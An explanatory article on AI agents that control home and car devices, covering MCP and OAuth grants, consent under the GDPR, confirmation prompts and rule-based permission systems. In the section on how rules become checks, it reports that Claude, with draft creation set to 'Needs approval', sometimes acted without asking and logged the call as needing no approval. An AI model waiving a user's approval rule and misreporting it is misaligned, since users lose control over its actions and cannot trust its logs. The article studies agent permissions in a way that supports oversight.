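# AI agents that control home and vehicle devices, and the limits of user consent

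## How an AI agent comes to control a home or a car

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, often several in a row. Agents first spread as tools for writing code and handling email. They can now also control devices in a house or car, including lights, heating, cameras, speakers, the navigation system and, where the maker allows it, the locks. This rarely requires new hardware. A thermostat that already accepts commands from a phone app can accept them from an agent once somebody has given the agent access.

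An AI agent controls a device in a home or car through a series of connections. A person types or speaks a request, such as to turn the heating down whenever the house is empty. The agent, which may run on a company's servers or on the person's own laptop, works out what the request involves and sends instructions to a platform where the person has an account, such as Google Home. The platform passes each instruction to the device, either over the home network or through the manufacturer's servers. Readings and recordings travel back the same way. Each connection has its own sign-in and terms, and the person may well have set the connections up years apart and for different reasons.

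### MCP and OAuth

Most of this control relies on two technical standards. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic published in November 2024, which lets agents discover and use the tools that a service offers. A company that wants agents to reach its service runs an MCP server at a fixed network address. The agent's software connects to that address and fetches a list of tools, each with a name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it takes. The model picks a tool from the list and fills in the inputs. The resulting request, for instance "set thermostat to 20 °C", is a tool call. The server carries it out or refuses it and returns a result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

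Google's *MCP Reference* defines a tool as something a server exposes to a model "to perform an action in the real world". The server documented on that page has only one tool, which searches Google's developer manuals. The definition rightly covers both searches and physical actions, because the model looks up a manual page the same way it switches off a boiler, by producing a short piece of structured text with a tool's name in it. Any difference in how carefully the two are handled has to come from the server, the agent's settings or the person.

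MCP settles how an agent and a service exchange messages. Whether this agent may act for this person is a separate matter, and here most services rely on OAuth, the common sign-in standard by which a person lets one service act on their account at another without sharing a password. In its usual form it goes like this:

1. The agent opens a web page that belongs to the platform. The person signs in there, so the agent never handles the password.
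2. The platform shows a consent screen with the name of the app and the access it wants. That access is the scope: what a permission covers in devices, actions, data, times and conditions.
3. If the person approves, the platform sends a one-time code to a web address that the app's developer registered beforehand, the redirect URI.
4. The agent's software trades the code, together with a client ID and a secret that identify the app, for an access token. This is the digital credential that the agent attaches to every later request as proof of permission.

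Once a person has approved an app's access, the platform checks the app's access token rather than the person. Most such tokens work for anyone who has a copy. Google's access tokens expire after about an hour, but Google can also give the app a refresh token, which the app uses to get new access tokens without the person being present. The person therefore takes part only once, at the start, and the app relies on that approval afterward.

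An agent's access often also depends on an older OAuth link, which is easier to forget. Google's *Implement an OAuth 2.0 server* tells device makers how to connect their customers' accounts to Google. The maker runs its own branded authorization page, which is responsible for "finding or obtaining consent from users for data access". Someone who links a lamp maker's account to Google Home this way agrees to let Google control the lamps. If an agent later connects through Google Home, its commands rely on that earlier approval. The lamp maker's consent screen, which the person may have clicked through to use a voice command, did not mention an agent from another company.

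### Google's Home MCP

On 16 September 2026, Google announced Home MCP, a service that combines all these parts. The same day, 9to5Google's *Google Home MCP lets Antigravity, Claude, OpenClaw, & more control your smart home* (2026) reported that the service lets a personal agent interact with smart-home devices through the protocol. Google named its own Antigravity, Anthropic's Claude, and the open-source Hermes and OpenClaw, but any other agent that supports MCP tools can also connect. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) reported that early access required a Google Home Premium Advanced subscription, at $20 a month, and was limited to the United States and to English. *Google Home is going agentic via integration with the MCP standard* (Bonk, 2026) reported that subscribers would get the early build over the following weeks.

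The setup looks more like a task for a developer than for a consumer. The table follows the steps Constantin lists, with the ordinary OAuth sign-in added at the end.

| Step | What the person agrees to or decides | What the step leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Create a project in Google Cloud, the company's service for developers, and enable the Home API | To act as the developer of a small app | Everything about the home |
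| Configure the OAuth consent screen | What the app is called and what access it will request | Whether anyone else in the house agrees |
| Create a client ID and secret, and enter the agent's redirect URI | Which agent software may apply for access | Where the agent's operator sends and stores what it reads |
| Publish the app | To take the app out of testing | When the permission should end |
| Sign in and approve | That the agent may use the account's devices and history | Which rooms, which hours, and which actions need a second look |

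Something odd happens in the second and last rows. OAuth's consent screen exists to protect a user from a developer: a stranger has built an app, and the screen shows the user what the stranger wants. With Home MCP the user *is* the developer. The person who fills in the consent screen is the person who then reads it and clicks approve, and the actual stranger, the company or project behind the agent, has no part in writing it. It gets odder still, because Google suggests that users have the agent do the configuration for them. Somebody who takes that advice has the agent prepare the very grant under which it will operate. (The prompt that Google supplied for the purpose still pointed to a test server, Constantin noticed, which gives a fair idea of how early this is.)

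Publishing the app is probably more than a formality. Under Google's general rules for Cloud projects, a refresh token for an external app expires after seven days while the app is in testing, and publishing the app removes that limit. If the rule applies here, publishing makes the connection more convenient but also turns a one-week permission into a standing one, and a person following the instructions has no particular reason to notice.

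Google has ways of checking apps before people grant them access, and they vary in strictness. For Device Access, an older and separate way to connect to its Nest cameras and thermostats, Google does not require verification for personal use. The person may see the message "Google hasn't verified this app" and can get past it through a link marked Advanced. Google's *Set up OAuth for your Android app* describes a stricter rule for phone apps that use its Home APIs, under which no one can grant permission to an app still awaiting verification. The page also describes a 100-user cap for unregistered apps and mentions grants restricted by type of device, so Google has built finer controls than whole-home access for at least one kind of software. Someone connecting an agent to their own home through their own project looks much more like the personal-use case. A warning screen would be accurate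 but not much help to them, because they are the unverified developer it warns about.

According to Constantin, the agent gets access to every device in the account and each device's event history. The devices range from Nest doorbells and thermostats to light bulbs that use Matter, an industry standard for smart-home devices. The history matters as much as control of the devices. Google's Advanced plan, which early access requires, includes 60 days of event video, ten days of continuous recording and a "whole-home history" of activity across all devices. Google listed four things that its early testers had built. One agent summarised footage across cameras, so that a parent could ask what the children did when they got home and receive the clips. Another used the record of device states to count the week's loads of laundry or the hours the lights stayed on. A third played a spoken message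 through a speaker when a long task was done, and a fourth generated a dashboard to replace Google's own app.

None of those four examples turns anything off. Google's showcase for letting agents control a home is mostly about reading information from it, so someone who judges Home MCP by the risk of a light going out at the wrong moment is considering only the smaller part of what it offers.

The agent can't unlock a door. Google blocks this, and no setup step lets the owner lift the block. This makes it a hard limit, a restriction that the user cannot switch off by consenting. Google also restricted home controls when its chatbot Gemini first gained them. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, quoted the help text, which described the controls as "for convenience only" and excluded some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage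 doors. For those actions, Gemini would give the user a link to the Google Home app. In 2026, camera footage comes first among Google's examples. This may not be a reversal, since reading footage is different from operating a camera, but it does show pressure to let agents do more.

Google's developer documentation warns that connecting an agent "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour", depending on the agent. Google controls the server and the list of tools but not the model that chooses among them, so households that follow the same setup with different agents will have agreed to different things.

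### Assistants in cars

A connected car has much the same chain, with the carmaker in place of the platform. The owner has an account with the carmaker, and a phone app sends commands through the carmaker's servers. Software can use that connection to read data, such as the battery level or the car's location. It can also change comfort settings, such as cabin temperature or music, and issue commands that affect the locks, the route or the driving. A mistake with the locks is more serious than one with the comfort settings because it may let someone steal the car.

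Volkswagen took a cautious approach when it announced in January 2024 that it was adding ChatGPT to IDA, the voice assistant in models such as the Golf, the Tiguan and the electric ID.7. According to the company, IDA controls the infotainment system, navigation and air conditioning, while ChatGPT answers general questions. Volkswagen also promised that ChatGPT would get no access to vehicle data. When a driver asks for 21 degrees, an older command system runs the same fixed function every time. Because the language model doesn't operate any of the car's devices, it is not really an agent where the car is concerned.

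When Tesla put Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, into its cars in July 2025, it told drivers in the release notes that Grok did not issue commands to the car. An update in December 2025 let Grok add and change navigation destinations. In most cars, the driver can ignore a new route. But Tesla also sells a driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that steers along the navigation route while the driver watches the road. When that system is on, the car turns to follow the new route unless the driver takes the wheel. Changing the destination then comes close to a driving command, even though nobody has given Grok a separate tool for driving.

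Outside software can also access a Tesla through the Fleet API, an interface for developers. It uses OAuth, with separate scopes for vehicle information, location, commands and charging commands, so an owner can let an app see the battery level without letting it see where the car is. But the commands scope covers both heating and locks. An owner who wants an agent to defrost the windscreen must also let it unlock the doors and start the car for someone without a key. Many of the cars also require the owner to add the app's digital key to the vehicle before the app can send commands, but that key doesn't separate heating from locks either.

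One Fleet API command operates a garage-door opener, if the car has the feature and is close by. An agent connected to both the car and the home might therefore open the garage of a house even though Google will not let it unlock the front door. Each company set limits for its own product and could not set them for the other's.

Both carmakers alter these functions through software updates, so they can change after the sale whether an assistant only talks or also controls the car. In July, Tesla owners could read that the chatbot could not command the car, and this remained true for about five months.

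### Consent and permission

The usual legal test for consent comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Consent must be freely given, so the person must be able to refuse without suffering for it. It must be specific to a stated purpose, and informed, meaning the person knows at least who wants the data and what for. It must be unambiguous, given by a statement or a clear affirmative act; silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. The person must also be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it. California's privacy law defines consent in very similar words.

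Home MCP does well on some of the law's requirements for consent. Connecting an agent is voluntary, and a subscriber who sets up a Cloud project, a client secret and a redirect URI has clearly acted affirmatively. Specific consent is much harder to achieve, because one approval covers both the thermostat and two months of video of the children coming home, for purposes the person will decide on later. Informed consent is harder still, for a reason the law's drafters are unlikely to have had much in mind. The company offering the connection warns that the results may be unexpected, and although a person can understand that risk, they can't be told in advance which actions they are agreeing to, because the model hasn't selected them yet.

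The GDPR covers personal data, so its test for consent applies to the footage and the laundry record but has little bearing on whether a boiler should be switched off. It also does not govern a service open only to subscribers in the United States. Its five conditions are still the best available way to judge whether an agreement is real, and they work reasonably well for actions as well as data.

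The platform stores permission, the technical grant that lets an agent read data or perform an action, whether or not real consent stands behind it. Consent is a person's informed and voluntary agreement that something may be done. The platform can check a token but not a person's state of mind, and either permission or consent can exist without the other. Suppose a subscriber connects an agent in September to count loads of laundry, then loses interest and forgets about it. In December the token may still give access to every camera in the house, and it would be a stretch to call that consent. Another subscriber thinks carefully and decides to have the agent let the plumber in at ten. That is consent by any standard, but Google refuses the permission. The permission also covers the child who appears in the camera clips, although the child never agreed to anything.

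An agent that only handles files raises some of these problems too, and some of its actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. But files can often be restored from a bin, a backup or an earlier version, and houses mostly have no equivalent. If an agent turns the heating off on a freezing night and a pipe bursts, turning the heating back on does not mend the pipe. In its old help text for Gemini, Google told people not to rely on the chatbot for anything that could cause injury if it failed to start or stop.

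Devices also affect people who are only nearby. Google's *simpler smarter living with gemini for home* advertises event descriptions detailed enough to distinguish a partner filling the bird feeders in the backyard from a neighbour walking past. The neighbour has no account and sees no consent screen, but appears in a searchable text record that an agent may be able to read. A passenger in a car, or a guest asleep in a room with a smart thermostat, is similarly affected without being asked for consent.

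Unlike a folder on a laptop, a car or a doorbell often sends its maker telemetry (data on location, driving or use) after the sale and depends on the maker's servers to work properly. The maker can add or remove functions, or cut off access entirely. Google, for example, reserves the right to terminate the accounts of developers who seriously or repeatedly break its Google Home policies. Some owners avoid part of this dependence by running the platform themselves with a program such as the open-source Home Assistant. However, according to Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* page, an agent can use all the sets of tools by default until the owner restricts them.

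Any agent that can operate a thermostat or a car raises three questions about permission. The first is how the agent obtains it, whether through one approval during setup, a prompt before each action, or rules the owner wrote beforehand. The second is which devices, actions, data and periods of time the permission covers, and who sets those limits. The third is what a person who changes their mind has to do, and in how many places, before the permission actually stops working.

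## The case for asking before each important action

An AI agent could ask the user before each important action. The model hasn't selected its actions at setup, but it has selected one by the time it is about to act. A confirmation prompt, which asks a person to approve or refuse one action before it happens, can therefore name the specific action the person is agreeing to.

The person may also know something the agent doesn't. Suppose a couple has told an agent to turn the heating down whenever the house is empty. One January morning both of their phones are at work and no motion sensor has fired since eight, so the agent concludes that nobody is home. But the wife's father arrived last night and is asleep in the spare room. The couple weren't thinking of him when they gave the instruction. If the agent asks the wife before it turns the heating down, she can tell it he is there. An agent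 with access to the doorbell footage might have worked this out itself, and it will sometimes know better than the owner who is home, but cameras can't show what the owner wants done about it.

Developers make the same argument about office software. *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents*, a guide from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, describes an agent that books staff leave. An employee who asks for three days off may only want to know whether the days are available, or may have typed the wrong date. In either case, an agent that makes no mistake could still book unwanted leave, because it lacks a fact that only the employee has. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends pausing agents "only for the decisions where human judgment actually changes the outcome".

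Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, measured the benefit of checking an agent's work before the end of a task. They had eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart, and seven disliked checking only at the end. One said of an agent that had made a mistake: "If it had stopped there, maybe I could have clarified what my intentions were." The researchers then built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected total time, weighing the time each check takes against the work wasted if an error is found late. Of 48 people who tried it, 39 preferred it to a single check at the end, and tasks took 13.54% less time on average.

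That supports some checks along the way, but not a check at every step, about which another participant said, "I'd rather do it myself". The researchers also counted only the time it takes to find an error and redo the work, which leaves out damage such as a burst pipe. The time that checks save will probably shrink as agents make fewer mistakes, since the paper used benchmarks on which agents often succeeded only 30% to 60% of the time. Fewer mistakes wouldn't remove the need to ask in a case like the father in the spare room, because even a flawless agent might have no information about him.

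The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification requires the host, the application that runs the agent, to get the user's explicit consent before invoking any tool. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) only recommends that a human always be able to deny a call and that applications show confirmation prompts. It leaves the design of those prompts to developers. A tool call has no required field that records an approval, so the call itself doesn't show the receiving service whether the application asked anyone.

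### How a confirmation prompt works

When the model produces a tool call, the software holds it until a person approves or rejects it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of safeguards for agents, calls this runtime approval and finds that it is the only category of safeguard that pauses the agent for a human decision.

The protection a confirmation step gives depends on which software holds the call until the user approves it. Under MCP, the agent's application does this, so an application without prompts sends the call without asking. Google's *Secondary User Verification*, a guide for device makers, describes a check on the maker's server instead. When Google's voice assistant sends a command, the server returns an error code meaning that it needs a further answer. The Assistant then asks the user and resends the command with the answer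 attached. The server won't carry out the command without that answer, but a spoken "yes" reaches it as a field set to "true", so it can't confirm that anyone said it.

The prompt has to describe what will happen, which may be more than the person asked for. In one of Google's examples, someone tells the Assistant to put the air conditioner in heating mode. The manufacturer's server reports the temperature the unit would run at, and the Assistant asks whether the person is sure about 28 degrees. The person never mentioned that temperature, and many people would refuse it. When someone asks to unlock a door, the Assistant asks only for the security code. That is reasonable if the person has just made the request, but if an agent initiated the action, the person would be giving a code without knowing what it opens.

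AWS recommends that the person also see the agent's reasoning, the data behind it and the likely consequences, with the deciding facts easy to find. For the heating, the request might read, "Lower the heating to 12 °C until 17:00? No motion since 08:00, both phones away." The daughter of the man in the spare room can see at once that the agent has missed him. The answer must also come from someone entitled to give it, which is the reason for a PIN. AWS also recommends logging who answered and when.

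Finally, an approval should cover only the action described in the prompt. Suppose a man approves "unlock" at 5 p.m. so that a courier can leave a parcel inside the front door. If the system applies his approval to every later use of the unlocking tool, it also covers unlocking the back door at 2 a.m. He meant only to let an expected visitor open the front door at an hour when somebody in the house would be awake.

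Tying the approval to the exact inputs would stop the agent from unlocking the back door, but not from unlocking the front door at 02:00, nine hours late. In Google's format, a lock command identifies the device and gives the instruction "lock: false", but doesn't include a time. The approval therefore also needs an expiry time and a limit on how many times the agent can use it. *SUDP* (2026), a proposed protocol for agents that act with a person's passwords and keys, includes both. It defines an approved operation by its type, target and constraints, who may use it, when it expires and how many times it can be used. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) has the system store the complete call when it requests approval and later run that stored copy, so the inputs can't change while the person is deciding.

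European banks already follow a rule of this kind. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires that the payer know the amount and the payee, and that the bank generate a code that works only for that amount and payee.

### Second verification and Amazon's two forms

The best-established prompts for home devices are the ones that guard locks. Google requires makers to ask for a PIN before its Assistant unlocks a door, disarms an alarm, switches a camera on or off, or opens a door, garage, gate or window. It also requires one before the Assistant restarts or updates a router. A maker can make the question depend on circumstances, for instance by asking for the PIN only when the owner's key fob is not near the door. (Home MCP needs no PIN for unlocking, since Google blocks that action altogether.)

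Google allows makers whose devices connect through the cloud to let users turn the PIN off once they have set it up, as long as the opt-out wording is precise and clear. Perrigo (2021), in *Google sets some guidelines for Assistant-enabled smart devices*, reported that makers had to display a warning, for which Google supplied a template, and that users who accepted it relieved the maker and Google of responsibility. A user can therefore approve every future unlocking at once, with no particular door, hour or visitor in mind, which is very different from the approval the PIN was meant to secure.

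Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building AI agents, gives developers two ways to have a person check an action before it runs. With user confirmation, the person sees the function the agent would run and the values it would use, then chooses Confirm or Reject. In Amazon's example, the agent can look up an employee's leave balance without asking but needs confirmation to book, change or cancel leave. With return of control, the agent prepares the action and passes it to the application, which shows the person a form they can edit. The application then carries out the action itself, with any edits.

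For a thermostat, user confirmation would let someone refuse a setting of 28 degrees, and return of control would let them change it to 21. However, the agent checks the request before the person edits it, so the edit itself goes unchecked by the agent. In an AWS example, an employee with five days of leave asks for three, passes the agent's check, and then changes the form to 100. Only the company's leave system can then reject the request. A thermostat would need its own upper and lower limits for the same reason. With either method, the developer decides which actions need a person's answer, and the household may disagree about which actions are important.

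### One day in one home

The number of prompts depends heavily on where that line falls. The table describes an invented winter weekday in a house where an agent controls the heating, lights, locks, cameras and oven, on a platform that lets it operate all five.

| Agent's action | Times, and prompts if it asks about everything | Can anyone undo it? | Who is affected | Prompts if it asks about the irreversible |
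|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check heating, lights and appliances every hour | 24 | Nothing to undo | Hardly anyone | 0 |
| Switch or dim lights | 14 | Yes | Whoever is in the room | 0 |
| Adjust the heating by a degree or two | 6 | Yes | Everyone at home | 0 |
| Lock the doors at 23:00 | 1 | Yes | A teenager who is still out | 0 |
| Summarise camera clips for a parent | 2 | No, the footage has left the platform | The children, a passing neighbour | 2 |
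| Unlock the front door for the plumber | 1 | The lock yes, the visit no | Everyone at home | 1 |
| Switch off the hall camera while the plumber works | 1 | No, nobody can recover the missing footage | The household and the plumber | 1 |
| Turn the heating off on a freezing night | 1 | The setting yes, a burst pipe no | Everyone at home | 1 |
| Preheat the oven before anyone is back | 1 | The setting yes, a fire no | The household and the neighbours | 1 |
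| **Total** | **51** | | | **6** |

Fifty-one prompts a day is one every 28 minutes, including hourly requests to read the thermostat while the whole family is asleep. People approve prompts without much scrutiny even when they get far fewer. A busy household might read about six a day at most.

Instead, software often decides whether to ask based on whether an action only reads data or changes something. The Model Context Protocol (2026) suggests that an application might automatically approve a tool that a trusted server has marked as read-only, and ask before a destructive one. AWS's baseline also lets read-only operations proceed, but requires one person's approval even for low-risk changes. In this house, that would mean 25 prompts, more than half of them about lamps. There would be none for the camera clips, because watching the children come home is read-only, even though it probably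 intrudes on them more than anything else the agent does all day.

A test based on reversibility also misses some harms. Anyone inside can unlock the doors after 23:00, but a teenager who is still out is locked out until someone does. A seventh prompt would cover this, or the agent could use something lighter. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a middle tier in which the agent notifies the user and leaves a brief window, such as 30 seconds, to cancel. A parent who knows that the teenager is out can then cancel. The same guide suggests that a system could learn to stop asking about things the user always approves, but a user may always approve because they have stopped reading the prompts.

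No one can permanently sort actions by risk, because the risk depends on the circumstances. Turning the heating off overnight is harmless in July but may not be in January. AWS advises developers to combine the type of action with signals such as the time of day and recent anomalies. A home agent would also need the weather forecast. AWS also recommends using fixed rules, rather than a language model, to make the final decision about which actions are risky.

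### Prompts in a moving car

All of this assumes a person who can stop and read. In *Touchscreens in Motion*, Shen, Hwang and colleagues (2025) had 16 people tap targets on a tablet beside the wheel of a driving simulator as they drove, with a spoken memory task making some stretches harder. Their sideways deviation on the road rose by 41.9% when they used the touchscreen. Their tapping performance, which combines speed and accuracy, was 58.1% lower than that of people who were not driving. Under high mental load, their glances away from the road shortened from about 1.2 seconds to 0.9. A single prompt would disturb the steering for much less time, because it needs only a tap or two instead of a continuous series. The shorter glances are more worrying for consent, because they suggest that drivers give a prompt the least attention when they are busiest.

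Guidelines from the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, limit each glance a driver takes at a built-in screen to two seconds, and the total glance time for a task to 12 seconds. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a driver can read about eight words in one glance. The prompt "Unlock the back door of the house now?" uses all eight without giving the reason for unlocking it.

Drivers can speak to an agent while keeping their eyes on the road. In *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent* (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026), 32 drivers talked to Gemini Live, Google's conversational assistant, on public roads. The mental load was similar to that of a hands-free phone call and did not build up over longer conversations, and glances averaged well below two seconds. Two of the five authors work for Google, but the result fits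 earlier research that found hands-free calls did not increase crashes in everyday driving.

Monk and colleagues measured the demand on the driver, though, not the quality of the driver's decisions. Someone may be able to talk safely while driving and still agree to something they would have refused when not driving. A spoken prompt is also hard to check, since the driver has to remember the device, the value and the reason rather than look at them again. NHTSA has not yet published guidelines for voice systems.

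Supporters of prompts can reply that many requests can wait until the car is parked, such as sending a month of trips to an insurer or changing the overnight charging schedule. *Agent-First Tool API* describes a design in which an agent waiting for approval can get on with other tasks and pick up the stored action when the answer arrives. If no answer comes in time, AWS recommends a safe fallback, usually blocking the action. This works even for some requests that can't wait. If a Tesla is steering itself along a route and the driver doesn't respond when the assistant proposes a new destination, the car stays on the route the driver already chose.

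Asking before each important action fails when doing nothing is the dangerous choice. Suppose a sensor detects water under the kitchen sink while the owner is driving on the motorway, and the agent proposes to close the main valve. If the agent waits for the owner to park, the kitchen floods. If it asks aloud, it distracts them from driving with a question that has an obvious answer, which they could have given when they fitted the valve.

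## The case for rules set in advance

A standing rule is an instruction, set in advance, that allows a class of actions, forbids it, or requires the agent to ask first. If the owner of the leaking kitchen had a rule that allowed the agent to shut off water during a leak, the agent would close the valve without asking.

People who favour standing rules argue that they lead to better decisions as well as faster ones. Someone choosing a temperature range in advance can look at last winter's bill and ask the rest of the family, which they can't do when answering a prompt at a red light. One decision also covers hundreds of later actions, so people are more likely to read the few prompts that remain. And the software applies the rule at 3 a.m. or during a holiday, when a prompt would go unread.

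A standing rule for an agent sets bounds and lets the agent choose within them. For example, it may let a heating agent choose 17 °C on a mild morning and 21 °C when a child is ill, but not 30 °C. The rules that homes have used for decades specify the exact action, as when a heating timer sets 19 °C at 06:30 every day, whether or not anyone is in.

### A rule table for one home

The table shows four rules for an invented home, on a platform that lets an agent operate the front door.

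| Rule | Device | Action | Condition | Decision | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heating | Set the temperature | 16 to 22 °C | Allow | After 30 days |
| 2 | Robot vacuum | Start cleaning | Between 09:00 and 17:00 | Allow | After 30 days |
| 3 | Front door | Lock | None | Allow | After 30 days |
| 4 | Front door | Unlock | None | Never | None |

A rule covers a request if its device and action match those in the request, its condition holds and it has not expired. The platform refuses a request if any "never" rule covers it. Otherwise, it allows the request if an "allow" rule covers it, and asks the owner if no rule does.

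On day 12, at 06:30, the agent requests 19 °C. Rule 1 covers this request and no "never" rule applies, so the platform changes the heating without asking the user. If the agent had requested 24 °C, the platform would have asked first.

At 18:30 the same day, the agent tries to start the vacuum. Rule 2 no longer applies and no other rule covers the request, so the owner gets a prompt. Rule 2 would have allowed a request at 16:55, and the vacuum might still have been running at 17:40, because the rule limits only when cleaning starts. An owner who wants quiet by 17:00 has written the wrong rule and will probably discover the mistake by hearing the vacuum after that time.

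In the third request, two rules conflict. The owner has booked a plumber and adds rule 5, which allows the agent to unlock the front door on Tuesday between 10:00 and 10:15. At 10:02 on Tuesday the agent tries to unlock it. Rules 4 and 5 both cover the request, and a "never" rule always wins under the definition above, so the door stays locked. The owner obviously meant rule 5 as an exception. A platform could let the plumber in by giving priority to the more specific rule. But then any "allow" rule that is narrow enough could override a "never" rule, even if the agent drafted the "allow" rule and the owner approved it with a tap. Either policy is defensible, as long as the owner knows which one the platform uses before writing the rules.

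On day 31, rules 1 to 3 lapse and the agent has to ask about the heating again. Rule 4 has no expiry date because, if it lapsed, an attempt to unlock the door would produce a prompt instead of a refusal, and somebody might approve the prompt without reading it.

### Early smart-home permissions

The table treats locking and unlocking as separate actions, which smart-home platforms have often failed to do. *Security Analysis of Emerging Smart Home Applications* (Fernandes, Jung and Prakash, 2016) examined 499 apps for SmartThings, Samsung's smart-home platform, and found that 55% did not use all the rights that came with the capabilities they had requested. The platform granted rights in bundles, so an app that only needed to lock a door at night could also receive the right to unlock it. And 42% of the apps received capabilities they had neither requested nor used, because connecting an app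 to a device could give it access to the device's other functions. Developers often could not have avoided this.

Researchers then tried to divide permissions in ways closer to how people think about their homes. ContexIoT (2017) tied permission to the circumstances in which an app triggered a sensitive action, and asked the user again when those were new. *Tyche* (2018) grouped operations by risk instead. It asked experts and ordinary users to rate the risk of various device operations, found that the two groups largely agreed, and sorted 146 operations on 61 types of device into low, medium and high risk. In three existing apps, the new grouping cut access to high-risk operations by 60%.

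Those apps were fixed programs, so a researcher could read the code and list what each one needed. An agent chooses its actions as it runs, so it is much harder to predict which rights it will use. Limiting what it can do therefore depends more on the owner's rules.

### How a rule becomes a check

In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users set permissions for agents, and tried out five commercial agents. They distinguish three stages in handling a rule.

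The user first specifies the rule. Some systems offer a fixed set of choices, such as "always", "once" and "never". Others accept ordinary sentences, structured rules with blanks to fill in, or whole programs. The owner of the home above might enter 16 and 22 in two boxes, or type "keep the heating sensible".

The software then turns what the user entered into a machine-readable rule. If the user entered a minimum and maximum temperature, the software can use them without interpretation. If the user wrote a sentence, the systems generally use a language model to interpret it, and the model might convert "sensible" to 16 to 22 °C or to 18 to 25 °C. Some systems take no explicit rule from the user and predict one from the request and its context.

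Finally, the software enforces the rule by checking each tool call against it. Ordinary code can do this deterministically, so the same call under the same conditions always gets the same result. Alternatively, a second language model can judge the call, or the software can ask the user. Enforcement can't correct an earlier mistake. If the model wrongly derived a range of 18 to 25 °C, the code will still enforce that range.

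Michael and Roesner identified three aims among the 21 proposals. Twelve proposals kept the user's effort low, eleven based their rules on formal methods, which give each rule an exact meaning that software can check, and twelve enforced their rules deterministically. None fully combined all three. The aims conflict to some extent because the easiest ways to set a rule, typing a sentence or having software infer it, both depend on a model whose output can vary. Michael and Roesner still think the three can be combined, since several systems already achieve two. They also note that no proposal includes a proof that its enforcement code works correctly.

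The commercial agents mostly went to one of two extremes. In May and June 2026, ChatGPT's chat mode asked users to approve every action that needed permission, and Michael and Roesner found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without the approval that chat mode would have required.

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, offered a rule for each tool: "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked". But when Michael and Roesner set creating email drafts to "Needs approval", Claude sometimes created a draft without asking. The log listed the call as requiring no approval, and Claude explained that it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. An owner who chose "Needs approval" for a door lock would have set a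 clear rule, but it would give little protection if a model could waive it without telling them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was more open about its automated reviewer, which was off until the user turned it on. Once on, it applied to every tool in the session, so a homeowner could not have used it for the lamps and kept prompts for the cameras.

### Permissions attached to things

Most permission systems for agents control which tools an agent can use. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system that controls what those tools can reach, which it calls resources. Each application arranges its resources in a tree. In a calendar, for example, years contain months and months contain days. A camera maker could build a similar tree from a house, its cameras and the days each one recorded. A permission pairs a place in the tree with an action, such as reading the doorbell's clips from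 Monday.

When the agent makes a call, a function supplied by the application works out which permissions the call needs. AC4A then subtracts what the owner has granted:

Remaining = Need − (Have₁ ∪ Have₂ ∪ … ∪ Haveₙ)

AC4A allows a call only if the owner's permissions cover everything it requests, and it checks each kind of action separately. Suppose the agent wants to read the doorbell clips from Monday to Wednesday, but the owner has granted permission to read only Monday's and Tuesday's. AC4A blocks the whole call and shows the owner that permission for Wednesday is missing. Permission to read the clips also doesn't allow the agent to delete them.

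Rules about what an agent can access have an advantage over rules about which tools it can use, because an agent may have several ways to reach the same thing. An owner who bars an agent from the nursery camera wants the rule to hold whether the agent calls the official tool or opens the camera maker's website. AC4A applies the same permissions to both, and on a web page it covers the forbidden parts with a dark box before the agent sees them.

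Sharma and Grossman tested the system with two demonstrations, a game of tic-tac-toe and a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. When the agent had permission only to read the calendar for June 2026, it could not read July or add an event on 29 June. It could search for flights but could not book one until the user allowed that particular flight, and even then it could not read the credit card. Sharma and Grossman triggered these refusals on purpose and report no error rates, so the demonstrations show that the mechanism works but not how often it would go wrong in daily use.

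AC4A relies on the application's own function to report correctly what a call needs. If a camera maker's function reports that a call needs only Monday's clips when the call returns the whole week's, AC4A will let the whole week's clips through. Permission for one level of the tree also covers everything below it, including things the application adds later. Someone who grants access to "kitchen" when it contains a lamp and a kettle may also be granting access to a camera they install there later.

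AC4A could not apply the rule table above as it stands. It cannot compare values, so the maker would have to define "heating between 16 and 22 °C" as a separate resource from heating in general. Its permissions also last until someone removes them, so it could not enforce the 30-day expiry.

### Reusing an approval within bounds

AC4A relies on the owner to create permissions one at a time, which few people will enjoy doing for a whole house. ConLeash, the system presented in *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026), uses the permission prompts that people answer anyway. It sits between the agent and its MCP tools and turns each answer into a rule with limits.

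ConLeash describes every tool call by where the data comes from, where it goes, whether it is sensitive, and what the call does, such as read, write or delete. A new call passes without a prompt if it stays within an earlier approval on all four counts. Suppose a parent lets an agent read clips from the doorbell camera and summarise them in the chat. An ordinary "always allow" button would approve every later use of the clip-reading tool. ConLeash would prompt the parent again if the agent asked to read the nursery camera, because the source has changed, or to email a clip to a neighbour, because the destination has changed. The prompt offers several levels of permission, which in a home might cover this clip, this camera or all the outdoor cameras.

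When several rules cover a call, ConLeash applies the most specific ones, or asks the user if those disagree. The user can also write prohibitions in ordinary language, and these block a call even if other rules allow it. In the plumber's case, the door stays shut if the owner entered rule 4 as a prohibition, but if it is an ordinary rule, the narrower exception overrides it.

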